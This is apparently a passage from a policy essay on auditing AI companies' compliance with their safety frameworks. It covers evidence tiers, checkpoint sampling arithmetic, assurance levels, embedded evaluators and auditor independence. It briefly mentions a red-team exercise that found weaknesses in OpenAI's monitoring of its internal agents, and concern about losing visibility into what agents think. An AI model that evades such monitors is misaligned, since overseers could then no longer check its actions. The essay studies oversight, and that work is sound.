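### Records and interviews

Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's evidence into four tiers, each generally more revealing and more sensitive than the one before. The table's last column applies the tiers to the checkpoint promise.

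| Tier | Examples | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by managers | Who is responsible for testing |
| Procedural | Written procedures, approval emails, internal reports | That a procedure exists and that staff have used it |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, watching staff do the work | Whether staff still follow the procedure when a deadline is close |
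| Technical | System logs, test results, access to the models | Which checkpoints exist, when staff tested each one and what they found |

An auditor who sees only structural evidence can learn that the company has a head of testing, but not whether that person's team tested anything. Documents also tend to describe how work should happen. An engineer might mention in an interview that the team skips a test when the computing budget runs out, which would not appear in any written procedure.

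Interviews work only if employees speak freely. They may fear retaliation, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Homewood and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and suggest that a model launch or a rising company valuation could have the same effect. They recommend private interviews, anonymous channels and a clear explanation from management of what staff may tell the auditor. Letting the auditor choose whom to interview would also help, because it would prevent managers from putting forward only their most loyal staff.

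### Sampling the checkpoints

Suppose the company trained 60 major checkpoints in a year and missed the tests on six of them. The auditor has a complete list and draws 12 at random. The chance that all 12 come from the 54 tested checkpoints is

C(54, 12) ÷ C(60, 12) = (48 × 47 × 46 × 45 × 44 × 43) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 25%

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The auditor therefore has about a 75% chance of finding at least one missed test. This is slightly better than the 72% that the formula for back-checks would give, because the sample is a fifth of the whole list and the auditor never draws the same checkpoint twice.

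A clean sample, with no missed tests, would be weaker evidence of compliance than it sounds. If the company had missed 11 tests, an auditor who sampled 12 of the 60 checkpoints would still have a 6.6% chance of finding no missed tests. By the usual 95% standard, a clean sample therefore rules out only 12 or more missed tests, or at least a fifth of the total. With only 60 checkpoints, the auditor would do better to check all the test dates and keep the sample for slower work, such as judging whether the tests were thorough.

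The auditor should also find out what happened to each untested checkpoint. If staff deleted six the same day but hundreds of employees used a seventh for a month, the seventh would matter much more, although all seven would break the promise.

### When the list is incomplete

These calculations assume that the list of 60 checkpoints is complete. The next table shows what happens if the company leaves some untested checkpoints off the list.

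| Untested checkpoints left off the list | Length of the list | Chance that a sample of 12 finds a missed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 75% |
| 3 | 57 | 52% |
| 5 | 55 | 22% |
| 6 | 54 | 0% |

In the last case, the auditor could examine every checkpoint on the list and report perfect compliance. This could happen even if the company hasn't lied, because a list kept by the testing team may include only the checkpoints that somebody sent to the team. To find the rest, the auditor needs a list that somebody else made for another purpose.

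**Compute logs** record what the company's processors were doing. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a major checkpoint should show up in the logs even if the testing team never heard of it. If the 54 listed checkpoints account for only 90% of the computing power used in training, the auditor can ask about the other 10%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this compute accounting and warns that it is technically hard to do well. Compute accounting also misses small actions with large consequences, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

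**Release logs** show which models employees or customers could use, and from what date. Any model in use but missing from the list is either minor or an omission. The logs won't reveal checkpoints that nobody used, but these are usually less of a concern.

**Staff reports** can reveal things that no system recorded. An auditor could ask engineers on several teams which models they had used in the past month and check whether each one is on the list. Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewarding employees who reveal hidden models or unexplained computing.

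Both sets of logs are independent of the testing team, but the company still holds them. They protect well against carelessness and against concealment by one team, but would be much less useful if senior managers decided to falsify the records. The auditor would then need logs that nobody could alter without leaving a trace.

### Repeating some of the tests

Records can show that staff ran a test on a certain day, but not that the result was right. The auditor should therefore rerun a few tests, much as engineers in the Gujarat experiment took their own pollution readings. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. That is a sensible way to find consequential errors, but the auditor should also rerun some tests chosen at random, because otherwise nobody can estimate how common errors are across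 all the tests.

An auditor who repeats a company's test may get a different result even if the company didn't cheat, because models can give different answers to the same prompt and scores may shift with small changes in wording or settings. An exact repeat also requires nearly the same model, the original prompts and the scoring rules, some of which the company may consider secret. The auditor should decide before starting how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce the result, then run the test several times to see how much the score varies by chance.

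### How much assurance a finding carries

An auditor who spent three weeks reading documents and one who spent two years inside the company might both write that they "found no breach". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell such findings apart. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain. The table's last column again applies the levels to the 60 checkpoints.

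| Level | Time and cost | Access | What a clean result would justify believing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Test access to versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | The company says that it tested the checkpoints, and nothing the auditor saw plainly contradicts it |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, decision records, staff from several teams | The company tested the checkpoints that the auditor sampled, and probably most others, if it did not hide any |
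| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The company tested every major checkpoint, unless it carried out a very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company tested them all, even if it had strong reasons to cheat and the means to try |

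The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. An auditor at AAL-1 looks mainly at one system, and could give a well-protected public product a good report while missing a riskier research model that staff use internally. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when a conclusion that is right about the part examined is wrong about the company. Another example is an audit of a model whose filters the company later changes.

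They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They envision using AAL-4 for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

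For a voluntary framework, the move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most. An auditor at AAL-2 can detect negligence, favourable selection of results and gaps between policy and practice. The lapses Anthropic disclosed in 2024 were of this kind. Checking for deliberate fraud would require at least AAL-3, and nobody yet knows how to audit reliably at that level.

The levels describe what an auditor may see and do, but nobody has measured how often audits at each level catch a known breach. An AAL is therefore a useful label for the effort behind a finding, but readers can't yet convert it into a probability that the finding is right.

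### Publishing the findings and following up

Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to give its scope and any exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full text, while the public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The company's corrections and objections should stay on record so readers can see whether they changed the conclusion.

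In the checkpoint example, a useful public finding would be: "Staff tested 54 of 60 major checkpoints before use. We compared the list with computing and release records for the whole year and found no other major checkpoints. We did not assess whether the tests were adequate." A statement that the company "substantially complied" would be consistent with the same facts, but readers would learn far less from it.

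The company then has to fix what the auditor found. Homewood and colleagues say it could carry on regardless, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. They advise deciding which areas are key and which actions to delay before the review. This is sensible because a company with a launch planned for next week will be tempted to decide that the failed area was not key. After the six missed tests, for example, the company might have to test any of those checkpoints still in use and repair its register before training the next model. The auditor would need to return and check both.

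Brundage and colleagues say an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so the auditor should state which model version and settings the conclusion covers and which changes would invalidate it.

### Three levels of ambition

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
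|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| What evidence? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework as written | With a light set of controls | With a detailed set of controls |
| What becomes public? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
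| Does failure delay anything? | No | Yes, for a few key areas | Yes, for a broader set of key areas |
| How often? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Accounting firms have been recommended for this work because they have long experience of checking compliance and handling secrets, though they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so a joint team makes sense, although it costs more to set up and can make it unclear who is accountable for mistakes.

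Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two packages for an initial review. The minimalist package seems hardly worth having, because a reviewer who sees only charts, minutes and signed statements could not tell whether staff had missed six tests or all 60. The company could still announce that a famous firm had reviewed its compliance. Even the middle package leaves out technical evidence, including the logs that could show that a list is incomplete. A better first audit would cover fewer clauses, perhaps the five most important, and let the auditor see every tier of evidence for those.

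### What outside reviewers have done so far

METR has probably come closest to this kind of work. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, Anthropic provided an unredacted copy, a draft of its internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. For the February 2026 report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

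METR published two versions of its review of the February report, with an appendix on the differences between them. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines described in the updated version, and promised a further update if the revision materially changed its opinion (METR, 2026). Other auditors could copy this practice so that readers can see what changed.

These reviews mostly assess whether a company's argument about risk is sound, which the Frontier Model Forum would call confirmation. They don't check clause by clause whether staff followed the framework. METR has also tested some safeguards directly. In a three-week exercise, published in METR's *Updates* on 22 October 2026, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. An auditor could use such results as evidence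 that a control works poorly, even if the company has put it in place.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says the evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

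Control over publication had been an obstacle to agreement. Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the terms announced on 15 October, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR does not need approval before publishing.

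METR is so far the exception. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.
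- In the highest, which only METR has reached, they have employee-like access with similar rights to publish.

Readers of a favourable review from the lowest tier should remember that Anthropic could have stopped an unfavourable one. Stating the tier at the top of every report would help.

METR's arrangement seems to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Its access to systems and staff goes well beyond a few weeks of document review but excludes some technical information, and six people can't continuously monitor everything a large developer does. METR could audit compliance because it can examine safety practices, but the announcement does not commit it to doing so, and someone would have to choose that task over others.

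OpenAI is less far along, at least in public. On 9 October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

### Who pays, and who is available

METR does not accept payment for this work, but its *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. Although METR has no fees to lose, it could lose this access, which it needs for almost everything it does.

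Anthropic has made a different arrangement with Accenture, whose specialist AI business Faculty is to lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Its staff may do honest and useful technical work, but Anthropic should not present them as independent auditors of its compliance.

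Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's pay should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough if the auditor hopes for more work. They want rapid progress on payment models that avoid this problem, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the company to pay. In other industries, a common rule treats an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. They point out that this rule would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few clients. A firm that audited only six developers and charged each the same would get about 17% of its income from each. To get below 15%, it would need at least seven such clients or income from other kinds of work.

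A shared fund could solve part of this problem. Developers would pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and an outside body would assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Auditors might still hesitate to offend the industry as a whole.

Auditing is also limited by capacity. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is right if the task is to assess every risk in the company, but six people could plausibly check a few dozen clauses of one framework in a year if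 that were their main task.

Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, training academics for part-time audit work and creating an oversight body to inspect the auditors. Training and accreditation will take time, and Illinois requires audits beginning in 2028.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They alleged that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report.

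Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that the company told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

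OpenAI rejects this account. It said the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their public letter described. It said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It agreed with the letter's recommendations and repeated its commitment to outside evaluators. OpenAI said it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

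Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, because an employee can raise legitimate concerns and also mishandle confidential information, and a company can enforce a real policy selectively. METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring system, published two weeks after the letter, suggests that the company had not stopped working with METR, although the test may have begun before the dismissals.

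The case matters for auditing no matter who is right. The three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and anyone at OpenAI who has to brief an auditor has reason to wonder which answers could get them fired. OpenAI could reduce that fear by writing down what staff may share with an approved auditor and promising not to discipline anyone who follows those rules. An auditor could ask for both before starting work and report any refusal. The board could also review decisions to discipline an auditor's main contacts, so that the managers being audited don't make them alone.

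### Objections to audits

Developers' most common worry is security. An auditor who can read test logs and security procedures could leak them or become a target for hackers. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe a case in which someone from Amazon's cloud business found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. The risk is real, but the count covers incidents caused by third parties of all kinds, so it isn't good evidence of how often auditors cause them.

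Banks and defence contractors manage similar risks. Auditors can work on the company's premises and devices, leave a record of every file they open and see only what their part of the job requires. METR (2026) assigns information to six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. Auditors can answer most compliance questions without seeing the most valuable secrets. To check whether staff tested a checkpoint before using it, an auditor needs its identifier, the relevant dates and the test results, not its weights. Trade secrets therefore justify limiting access to particular material, but they are a poor reason to refuse a compliance audit altogether.

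A second worry is that passing an audit may mean little. Companies that treat the audit as a checklist may perfect the measures the auditor checks and neglect the rest. This worry is justified for weak audits, such as those that review only procedure, and better reporting would only partly address it. An auditor can list the clauses that nobody could test and state the level of assurance, but journalists may still report only that the company passed.

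Experts disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum notes that there are no technical standards for such tests, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare. This is a serious problem for claims that a model is safe, but it matters less for checking compliance, where many of the questions are about dates, approvals and whether a test took place. For questions that require judgement, two teams could assess the same evidence separately and publish how often they agreed.

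The pace of releases may be the hardest problem. METR's review of 5 November concerned models that Anthropic had in mid-July, about 16 weeks earlier. If a developer releases a new model every six weeks and an audit takes three months, at least two more models will appear before the auditor reports. Brundage and colleagues propose varying the timing by subject, with a deep review of governance once or twice a year, a shorter one for each major release or incident, and automated monitoring for settings that change daily. A compliance audit of the past year can't show whether the company kept its promises for a model released yesterday, but it keeps some value even when the models it covered are obsolete, because it shows whether the company usually keeps its promises.

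### Which faults remain

Audits can correct much of what goes wrong when companies report on themselves, but they correct some of the four faults better than others.

| Fault | What the auditor can do about it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Compare the company's list with computing logs, release logs and staff accounts | Anything missing from all of these |
| Favourable definition | Recount under the framework's ordinary meaning and publish both results | Terms that the framework leaves the company free to define |
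| Selective timing | Draw records from the whole year, including dates the company did not expect | Better behaviour in the weeks when staff know that auditors are present |
| False statement | Read the original records and repeat some tests | Falsified records, if the company controls every copy |

Audits do least to reduce the problem of favourable definitions, because the company wrote the standard and the auditor has no authority to rewrite it. They also introduce a new problem, because the public usually can't see the evidence and has to trust the auditor, who may be careless, short of time or anxious to keep access. The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose could reduce this second problem by rechecking auditors' work. The body would be worth starting before the first mandatory audits, while there are still few enough auditors to check them all.
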